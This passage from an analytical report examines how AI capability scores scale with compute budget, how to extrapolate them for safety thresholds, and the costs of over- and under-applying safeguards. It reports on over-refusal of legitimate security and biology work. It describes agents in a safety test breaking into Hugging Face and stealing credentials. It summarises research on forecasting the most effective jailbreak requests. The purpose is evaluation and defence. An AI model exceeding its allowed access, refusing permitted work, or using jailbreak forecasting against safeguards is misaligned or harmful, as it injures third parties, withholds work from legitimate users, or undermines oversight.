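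METR summarised each curve with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human experts would make equal progress. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the humans on larger ones. METR put the human cost of a 1% improvement at about $2,500, based on interviews with contributors and estimates of their working time. The resulting horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 highest. They depend heavily on that estimate. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost humans $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

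An attacker who can hire skilled people could use a horizon like this to estimate when spending more on the model stops being the best use of the budget. It is less relevant to an attacker without access to such people. A human working with an agent may also do better than either alone. Even the best model in the study made the training program only about 1.5% faster, so performance can keep improving over thousands of dollars of spending while the total gain stays small.

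#### Unsolved mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to submit its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so the feedback is about as reliable as it can be.

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then let the same version of Astra try again, with larger budgets and various changes to its setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617, so a $300 limit would have cut off every run that solved them.

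The additional attempts also produced successes slowly. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 in total, about 11 times the cost of the original benchmark run, and the share of problems solved rose from 3% to 7%. It made 172 attempts at the remaining problems without solving any. These numbers don't form a proper effort curve, because Epoch AI changed the scaffold and the number of attempts along with the budget. It acknowledges this limitation and suggests a more systematic test.

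By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The solutions show that other methods can solve some problems Astra failed to solve, but they don't show how Astra would have done with a larger budget.

#### Slowing gains on a scale without a maximum

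*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) avoids the 100% limit on success rates by using Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. It rates solutions that four agent systems produced on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens.

The paper's baseline is an agent that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Its rating rises by exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. If ten attempts compete against one and all eleven are equally likely to be the best, the odds are ten to one in favor of the ten, which corresponds to a 400-point gap.

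The agents instead revised their work as they went. They kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank. If that continues, an attacker with a very large budget would gain more from independent attempts than from letting one agent keep working, provided they could identify the best result. The log-linear rule would then overestimate what a single long run could achieve.

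Elo ratings measure how often one solution beats another, but not by how much. An agent could gain 400 points by making a program slightly faster every time. An evaluator would still need to know whether the improvement was large enough to cross a capability threshold.

### Where the measurements are missing

Developers' reports often omit the details needed to fill the gaps. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources, including benchmark papers, leaderboards and system cards (developers' reports on new models). Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 93% gave no cost limit and 56% did not say how many runs each task received. Without these details, a reader can't place a score on an effort curve. The review covers sources up to May 2026, so it does not describe the system cards for this autumn's models.

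None of the seven benchmarks is devoted to biology or chemistry. These are the most important missing subjects because companies set some of their strictest thresholds for them. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench tests advice to patients and doctors, but neither tests whether a model can guide someone through weeks of laboratory work.

If the self-checking explanation is right, returns in these subjects probably vary by task. A model that plans an experiment gets no result until someone runs it, which may take days, and the experiment may fail for reasons unrelated to the plan, so extra tokens might add little. But a model that designs a molecule with simulation software can test thousands of candidates in an afternoon, so extra tokens might keep helping for much longer. Neither the slope from the cyber tests nor the plateau from HealthBench can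 safely replace measurements of these tasks.

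## Whether truncated data can reveal a plateau

Most effort curves end well below the budget of a determined attacker. To estimate scores beyond the last measurement, an evaluator chooses a formula, fits it to the measured scores and calculates its value at a larger budget. Several formulas can fit the same scores almost equally well but give different estimates of the attacker's result, and can even differ on whether the model has a ceiling.

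### Four formulas

The log-linear curve, S = a + b·log10(B), extends the measured slope to larger budgets. It has no upper or lower limit, so at a small enough budget it gives a negative success rate.

An S-curve levels off:

S = L / (1 + e^(−k(log10 B − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the value of log10 B at which the score reaches half of L, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The evaluator can estimate L from the data or fix it at 100%. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, so anyone who fits it assumes that the score's growth will slow near the ceiling in the same way that it sped up at the start. Data from only the lower half of the curve provide no evidence for this assumption.

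A saturating exponential describes a model that closes the same share of the remaining gap with each extra token:

S = L(1 − e^(−B/B₀))

B₀ is the budget at which the score reaches about 63% of L. The score rises from 10% to 90% of L when the budget grows 22-fold. An evaluator who uses this formula therefore assumes that returns end soon after they begin to diminish.

With a power law in the failure rate, each tenfold increase in budget divides the failure rate by the same factor:

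1 − S = A·B^(−β)

If β is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase halves the failure rate, from 40% to 20% to 10%. The gains shrink, but the failure rate keeps falling towards zero, so the evaluator assumes that the model could eventually solve every task.

METR lists two common patterns in effort curves, the log-linear one and a power law linking score to spending. It adds that there may be no consistent relationship.

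### One set of scores, four predictions

A hypothetical model scores 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% as its budget rises from 1 million to 32 million tokens in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The table shows four curves that fit these scores and what each predicts at larger budgets.

| | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million | 32 million | 320 million | 3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | – | – |
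| S-curve, 35% ceiling | 10.4% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 31% | 34% |
| Power law in the failure rate | 10.0% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 25.0% | 34% | 41% |
| Log-linear | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 35% | 45% |
| S-curve, 100% ceiling | 10.0% | 13.8% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 41% | 59% |

The S-curve with the 35% ceiling has its midpoint at 10^0.75 (about 5.6) million tokens and a k of 1.143. The S-curve with the 100% ceiling passes through the first and last scores, which makes k about 0.73.

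With 100 independent tasks, each measured score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. No curve in the table misses a score by more than 1.2 points, so the evaluator has no statistical reason to prefer one. If each budget had its own tasks, the evaluator would need about 4,400 per budget to reduce the standard error to 0.6 points, half the largest miss. Using the same tasks at every budget lowers that number, because luck in the choice of tasks then affects all four scores alike.

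At 3.2 billion tokens, a hundred times the largest tested budget, the predictions range from 34% to 59%. An evaluator would add a margin of 9 points to the measured 25% if they trusted the lowest curve, and 34 points if they trusted the highest.

A fitted ceiling can come entirely from the choice of formula. The curve with the 35% ceiling matches all four scores to within half a point, so an evaluator could honestly report that it fits very well, even though the scores rise in a straight line.

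The S-curve with the 100% ceiling is a more cautious choice than the straight log-linear line, because it predicts a higher score at 3.2 billion tokens. Under a 55% threshold, the model passes on the straight line but fails on the S-curve. At 32 million tokens, the S-curve is still in its lower half, where it steepens as it rises. It gains about 14 points per tenfold increase in budget when the score is 25%, and 18 when the score is 50%. It stays above the straight line until both exceed 98%. A straight line is therefore most likely to underestimate an attacker when the measured scores are low, as they usually are when a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

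Results on individual tasks can rule out a curve that roughly fits the average scores. The saturating exponential, with a ceiling of 23% and B₀ at 3 million tokens, gives 6.5%, 15.1%, 22.2% and 23.0%, all within 4 points of the measured scores. If the evaluator ran the same 100 tasks at every budget, and the model kept solving those it had already solved, then it solved five tasks for the first time between 10 million and 32 million tokens. The curve predicts fewer than one, so the evaluator could reject it. The same check can't distinguish the two S-curves, because their predictions differ by fewer than two tasks in every interval.

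Testing at a larger budget would help more. At 320 million tokens, the two S-curves are 10 points apart, about twice the standard error. At that budget, a model with a 35% ceiling would already score 31%, so the evaluator would confirm the ceiling mainly by getting close to it. Under McFadyen and colleagues' one-point rule, the same model would count as still rising until about 12 billion tokens.

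Runs at small token budgets can also help. At 100,000 tokens, the log-linear curve predicts a 0% success rate, while the S-curves predict 4% and 5%. A few successes at that budget would discredit the log-linear curve, but they wouldn't show which S-curve has the right ceiling.

### How a mixture of tasks makes a smooth curve

A benchmark's curve averages over many tasks, and its shape may differ from the shape for any one of them. On a single task with success probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The 2024 repeated-sampling study found much slower improvement across whole benchmarks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

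They examined results from small models called Pythia on 128 mathematics problems, and from attempts to jailbreak several leading models (to get harmful answers despite their safeguards) with 159 prompts. On each problem or prompt, repeated attempts worked exponentially fast, as the formula predicts. But the average over problems usually followed a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

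Here a and b are constants. When success is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the failure rate, so the equation is almost the same as the power law in the failure rate.

The hardest tasks slow the fall in the average failure rate. Suppose the tasks' success probabilities, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. On a task that the model solves half of the time, the failure rate after 10 attempts is only 0.1%. Almost all the remaining failures come from tasks with a tiny p, which more attempts solve only gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A smaller b means a larger share of very hard tasks and slower progress.

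The power law does not hold if there are too few very hard tasks. Every jailbreak prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, within the permitted number of attempts, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law.

A different mixture, with success probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, produces a straight line for the same reason that an even spread of task lengths does. It has as many tasks with probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The line bends once the number of attempts approaches the number needed to solve the hardest solvable tasks.

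Before the bend, the average doesn't show whether the unsolved tasks are impossible for the model or just very hard. Consider two invented test suites:

- In the limited suite, the model can never solve 40% of the tasks. Its success probabilities on the other 60% lie evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.
- In the open suite, the model can solve every task, and the probabilities lie evenly on the same kind of scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million.

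| Attempts per task | Limited suite | Open suite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 84% |
| 1 million | 60% | 98% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the two success rates differ by less than one percentage point. After that, one levels off at 60% and the other climbs to nearly 100%. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 could not tell them apart with any formula, because the difference comes from tasks that the model has almost never solved by then.

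The mixture of problem difficulties is also specific to the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear partly because designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns. An attacker's tasks haven't been selected in either way, so they may produce a different curve.

Power laws outside AI have a similar history. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) recounts how researchers since Pareto found apparent power laws by looking only at the largest cities or companies. The pattern typically broke down when they included smaller ones.

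### Estimating difficulty task by task

An evaluator can make better use of truncated data by estimating how hard each task is before averaging. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* after examining why fitting a line to the averages works badly. Ordinary regression assumes that errors are independent and equally noisy, but scores at different numbers of attempts come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some scores are noisier than others.

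A power law may also appear only after many attempts. Kazdan and colleagues describe a failure rate that is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly. Suppose the rate after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 90% after one attempt to 16% after ten, and a power law through those two points predicts 0.5% after 1,000. The actual rate is 5%, because the slow term now accounts for almost all the failures. In this case, extrapolating from the first ten attempts overstates the model's capability.

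Their method fits a beta distribution, a flexible description of how success probabilities spread between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each problem. They then use that distribution to calculate the expected success rate after any number of attempts. They used between one and about 100 attempts per problem to predict success rates for up to about 1,000 attempts, and checked the predictions against 10,000 withheld attempts per problem. The method did as well as or better than earlier ones for every model and budget they tried.

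They also recommend spending more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, because after hundreds of attempts it makes almost no difference whether a model solves an easy problem 25% or 75% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested a related method on simulated data, where it estimated the power law's exponent as accurately as ordinary regression did while using 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute.

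These improvements are large, but they don't reveal a plateau. A beta distribution gives no weight to tasks with a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100%. An evaluator could add a share of impossible tasks to the formula, but would then have to estimate that share from tasks with no successes, which is the problem in the two invented suites.

The method of Kazdan and colleagues also requires independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't apply when a model reads an error message and repairs its code, as agents do in long runs. The method therefore suits an attacker who makes thousands of separate attempts better than one who leaves a single agent working for a week.

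### A forecast checked against larger samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could extrapolate from a few hundred harmful requests to the most effective of tens of thousands. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, so they could compare each forecast with the result in a much larger sample.

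Their method relies on the fact that a request that fails once may still have a small chance of working. It has four steps:

1. Measure each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer contains the harmful content.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such scores are in the sample.
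4. Extend the line to find the highest score to expect among a larger number of requests.

Under this method, −log p for the best request falls by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000, so that −log p falls by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 requests should work about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2%.

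Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts as this average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. However, many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

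The choice of curve made a large difference here too. When they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, it underestimated the best request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. In forecasts of how often requests would pass a fixed level of effectiveness that none had reached in testing, the bell curve was wrong by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude on average, and the line by about 0.8. Most of the bell curve's data came from ordinary requests, which provide little information about the extreme ones. But using only the top ten scores makes the forecast depend heavily on which requests happen to be in the sample.

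This is good evidence that an evaluator can usually forecast the results of a hundred times more attempts to within a factor of ten. It doesn't extend to the 100,000-fold gap that Brown describes, because Jones and colleagues tested increases of at most 1,000-fold. They drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so the results don't cover an attacker who changes tactics after seeing what fails. Their formula also rules out a plateau in advance, because the predicted probability for the best request approaches 100% as the number of requests grows.

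### One model, two scaffolds

Even a perfect fit describes only the protocol that produced the scores, as McFadyen and colleagues warn about their own curves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how large the difference can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. Its standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

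Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the one that used OpenAI's features. A larger budget doesn't explain the difference. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold for about $26,100 and 98.6% with OpenAI's features for about $17,300.

The scaffold also changes how scores vary across reasoning settings. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three highest settings. The gains shrank from 4.5 points to 3.4, and if they kept shrinking at that rate, the ceiling would be about 73%. That estimate is crude, because the settings are not evenly spaced and the higher ones cost less to run. But even a more careful fit to the same scores could not have predicted 98.6%, because the missing points depended on what the scaffold let the model remember. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored between 96.7%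 and 99.9% at all six settings, so that curve is flat mainly because the scores are already close to the test's maximum.

With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% at the low setting. An evaluator who stopped there would also have wrongly concluded that more reasoning made the model worse.

### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can test a formula by fitting it to scores at the smaller budgets and checking how well it predicts the score at the largest. This works only if the gap between the fitted budgets and the predicted one is as wide as in the real forecast. In the four-score example, all four kinds of curve, fitted to the first three scores, would predict the last to within about 3 points. That error is smaller than the standard error, and it gives almost no information about a budget a hundred times larger.

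To check a hundredfold forecast, the evaluator has to hold back the scores from the top hundredfold range of budgets. If the largest budget is 32 million tokens, only the scores at 320,000 tokens and below are left for fitting. If nearly all of those are zero, the data can't support so long a forecast. A formula that passes the check may still fail at larger budgets, since the curve may bend beyond the last measurement.

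The evaluator can also test the fit on simulated data. The evaluator invents a model with a known ceiling, generates scores with the same budgets and number of tasks as the real evaluation, and counts how often the fit recovers the ceiling. If the fit often gives 35% when the true ceiling is 100%, the evaluator shouldn't base a margin on it.

#### Reporting more than one curve

When several curves fit, the evaluator can report all of them with their predictions at the attacker's budget. In the four-score example, every curve in the table predicts a score between 30% and 70% at 3.2 billion tokens, so the model would pass a safety threshold of 70% and fail one of 30% whichever curve is used. At a threshold of 55%, the result depends on the curve, and the evaluator should pay for longer runs or assume the higher prediction.

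When an average rises, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting newly solved tasks separately from old tasks solved more reliably. In their analysis, a task counted as newly solved only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs, which excludes lucky single successes. If the model is still solving new tasks at the largest budget, it is too early to fit a ceiling.

#### Changing the scaffold

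A claimed plateau should also persist when the scaffold changes. Two months before the Astra results, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings. Repeating just the largest-budget runs with those settings would have been enough to show an evaluator that the apparent ceiling came from the scaffold.

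Evaluators should also vary how the model uses its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs began to beat one long run at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. A tester who compared the two approaches on FrontierMath at 5 million tokens would have seen no benefit from splitting the budget. Evaluators should therefore make this comparison at the largest budget available to them.

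## The costs of underestimating and overestimating

When several curves fit the same scores, a developer still has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. It may overestimate the model and pay for safeguards that prevent nothing, or underestimate it and leave out safeguards that would have prevented serious harm. The developer doesn't know which curve is right, but it can estimate how likely each mistake is and how bad its consequences would be.

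### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that the model crosses the capability threshold with the budget an attacker could spend. C_over is the cost of applying safeguards to a model that doesn't cross it, and C_under is the cost of leaving them off a model that does. The table shows how much more each choice costs than the right one.

| | Model crosses the threshold | Model stays below it |
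|---|---|---|
| Apply safeguards | 0 | C_over |
| Leave them off | C_under | 0 |

Applying safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_over, and leaving them off has an expected cost of p·C_under. Safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when p·C_under is larger than (1 − p)·C_over, which rearranges to:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

The fraction on the right is the trigger, the probability above which the developer should act. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, 9% if missing safeguards are ten times as harmful as needless ones, and about 2% if they are 50 times as harmful.

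In the four-score example, only one of the fitted curves put the model above the 55% threshold. A developer who gives that curve a 30% chance of being right should apply safeguards if C_under is more than about 2.3 times C_over (0.7 / 0.3). Many people would accept that C_under is that much larger for a model that might help with a serious attack, even though they think the model will probably stay below the threshold.

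C_under is easy to overstate because safeguards don't stop every attack, and they cost money even when the model is dangerous. It is the harm they would prevent minus their cost. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million in staff time, lost sales and refused work. Without them, there is a 10% chance that somebody will use a dangerous model to cause $20 billion of damage. Safeguards would halve that chance, preventing $1 billion of expected damage. C_under is then $980 million, 49 times C_over, and the trigger is 2%.

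### When to assume the worst curve

An evaluator who always assumes the worst curve applies safeguards if any curve that fits the scores crosses the threshold, however improbable that curve is. With a trigger of 2%, this often leads to the same decision as the rule. For example, if the steepest curve has a 5% chance of being right, safeguards are applied under both approaches. The decisions can differ when C_under is closer to C_over. If C_under is only three times C_over, the trigger is 25%, and a developer facing a 5% chance of crossing should leave the safeguards off.

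The worst curve is also hard to define. A curve could match all four measured scores, stay flat up to a billion tokens and then jump to 100%. No data from smaller budgets can rule it out, so an evaluator who ignores it must have judged it too improbable to matter. Readers can criticise that judgement more easily if the evaluator states the probability.

Still, worst-case reasoning is reasonable when nobody can trust the probabilities. The four curves fit the scores about equally well, so the 30% in the example comes from the developer's judgement, and another expert might say 1%. If every credible estimate is above the trigger, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the estimates fall on both sides of it, the developer can compare the worst result of each choice, which is C_over with safeguards and C_under without them. The developer would then apply safeguards whenever C_under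 is larger, which is the same decision as setting p to 50%. The method is crude, and a developer who used it for every model with any chance of crossing would again fail nearly all of them. It makes most sense when C_over is modest and C_under could be a catastrophe.

Irreversible harm also favours caution. A developer can remove safeguards when better evidence arrives but cannot recall published weights. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $50 million of expected damage per month from a dangerous model. If the developer hosts the model and would notice the mistake after one month, C_under is $30 million ($50 million minus the $20 million cost) and the trigger is 40%. If it publishes the weights and people use the model for three years, C_under is $1.78 billion and the trigger is about 1%. The same evidence could therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights.

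Worst-case assumptions also suit small uncertainties that can be settled conservatively with little downside. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example. When a model refuses a test question about dangerous biology, the tester can't tell whether it knew the answer, so OpenAI counts the refusal as a success when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. This can make a large difference, since GPT-5.2-thinking, an earlier model, refused or sidestepped 30% of the questions on one biology test.

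### What unnecessary safeguards cost

The best-documented harm is that models refuse legitimate work. Security staff have to study malicious code and attack techniques to stop them, so their requests look much like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models in the study refused or only vaguely answered 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening a system against attack.

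Explaining the purpose of a request made the models more likely to refuse it. They refused 21.8% of requests in which users mentioned that they had permission or were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those explanations from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to treat a claim of permission as an attacker's trick.

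The models were from 2024, and their refusals came from general safety training, which developers apply whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. The results show how much a crude safeguard can hinder legitimate users, but not how much a precautionary classification adds to that burden.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had the same problem during a real attack in July 2026. An autonomous AI system had broken into its network, and staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The blocked requests delayed the investigation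 but did not stop it, though a smaller company without its own hardware might have had more trouble. Hugging Face says it does not consider the episode an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

For scientists, the evidence is mixed. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes tests of 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Filters that screen requests before the model reasons about them caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself refused 4%. LatchBio concludes that the safeguards react more to words such as "pathogen" than to the underlying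 biology.

*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports more favourable results. Of the 52 models tested, almost all answered almost every harmless question, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. The two studies probably differ because SecureBio asked questions about biology, including some close to dangerous topics, while LatchBio gave agents research tasks full of words that a filter might flag. So a student may hardly notice the safeguards, while a virologist may lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

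Developers can't always tell afterwards whether they were right to refuse a user, so they may not be able to count their mistaken refusals. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how Anthropic cut off several users whose work looked suspicious, without knowing whether they meant any harm.

#### Delays and diverted staff

Safeguards also slow development. After its own agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. OpenAI also estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference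 it monitors. Only part of this burden comes from precaution about a new model's score, because OpenAI was also responding to the attack.

Safety researchers can lose time too. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed some of that work. It also said the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took several teams months of work. If a model doesn't need such safeguards, those teams could have spent the time on one that does. Shah and colleagues object to testing beyond what an attacker would do partly for this reason.

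A government's restrictions can do more harm than a company's own. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, partly because of a report that users could bypass their guardrails. Dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the government might weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their warning was a prediction by people who use such models, and it doesn't settle whether the restrictions were necessary.

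#### Warnings that lose credibility

A low trigger produces many false alarms even when the developer's probabilities are accurate. If a developer acts whenever a model has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, about 49 out of 50 warnings will concern models that never cross it. Each decision to act may be correct, but people who hear only the warnings could reasonably start ignoring them.

Direct evidence of this effect is thin. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* discusses distrust of AI companies' reports about misuse of their models, and accepts that some of the companies' motives are self-serving. But it is about threat reports, and nobody has measured whether precautionary classifications reduce trust in later classifications. A developer can limit any loss of trust by stating its estimate of the risk. If it says a model has a 5% chance of being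 dangerous, nobody should feel misled when the model turns out to be safe.

### What missing safeguards cost

C_under is harder to measure because no one has traced a mass-casualty attack to a developer underestimating its model's capabilities. Estimates rest mainly on hypothetical attacks, along with a few smaller incidents.

In one of these incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. They stole credentials and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging from later tests, the safeguards in the company's public products would have prevented the attack. The attack shows how missing safeguards can harm a company that had no part in the decision, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set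 C_under too low and the trigger too high. It isn't an example of a margin that was too small, because a mistaken effort curve didn't cause it.

Publishing a model's weights could do more lasting damage, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. In SecureBio's tests, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

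Open-weight models also reduce what safeguards on a hosted model can achieve. SecureBio estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. If an attacker could soon get the same help from an unrestricted model, safeguards on the hosted one mostly delay the attacker. Four months may be very valuable if defenders use them to repair software, but a developer should count only the harm its safeguards would prevent during those months, not all the harm the capability could ever cause. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability can't discount the harm this way, because no equivalent open model is available yet.

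### ChatGPT agent and the laboratory trial

OpenAI has classified several models as dangerous before it was sure that they were. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but would apply the High safeguards.

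The evidence at the time was mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts who spent several hours with it thought it could save experienced researchers days of work. But it scored below the median expert at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and the experts warned that its errors could set a partly trained user back by months. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements together could be enough for a model to cross it. It also treated its results as a lower bound.

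In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the decision as good practice. An online review, *ChatGPT Agent*, was more critical of the safeguards that followed, arguing that outsiders had no real way to check whether OpenAI had implemented the promised security. A month later, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, again without definitive evidence.

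#### What novices did in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models of that generation could help a novice. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. These models included o3 and, from August, GPT-5, but not ChatGPT agent.

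Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks, the estimate was 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If about seven of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, this second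 estimate means that AI might add two successes, with a plausible range from two fewer to nine more.

The result shows that models can do much better on tests than at helping people in practice. The models in the trial did well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but the novices often failed to get useful answers from them or to recognise wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. It is still unclear whether newer models would give more practical help. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), every model tested beat the median human participant on tasks such as designing DNA fragments, but these tasks didn't require anyone to handle cells.

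The amount of elicitation also matters for a safety margin. The heaviest AI user in the trial consumed 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allowed for a single attempt at a cyber task. Two in five users never uploaded an image. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that sending more questions wouldn't have helped much. But the trial is weak evidence about what a patient attacker with a good scaffold could do, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

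The developer can include this gap in p. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model's score would cross the threshold at the attacker's budget, and a 40% chance that a model with such a score would help a novice in practice. Then p is 12%. With a trigger of 2%, the developer should still apply safeguards. If missing safeguards did only five times as much harm as needless ones, the trigger would be 17%, and the laboratory evidence would reverse the decision.

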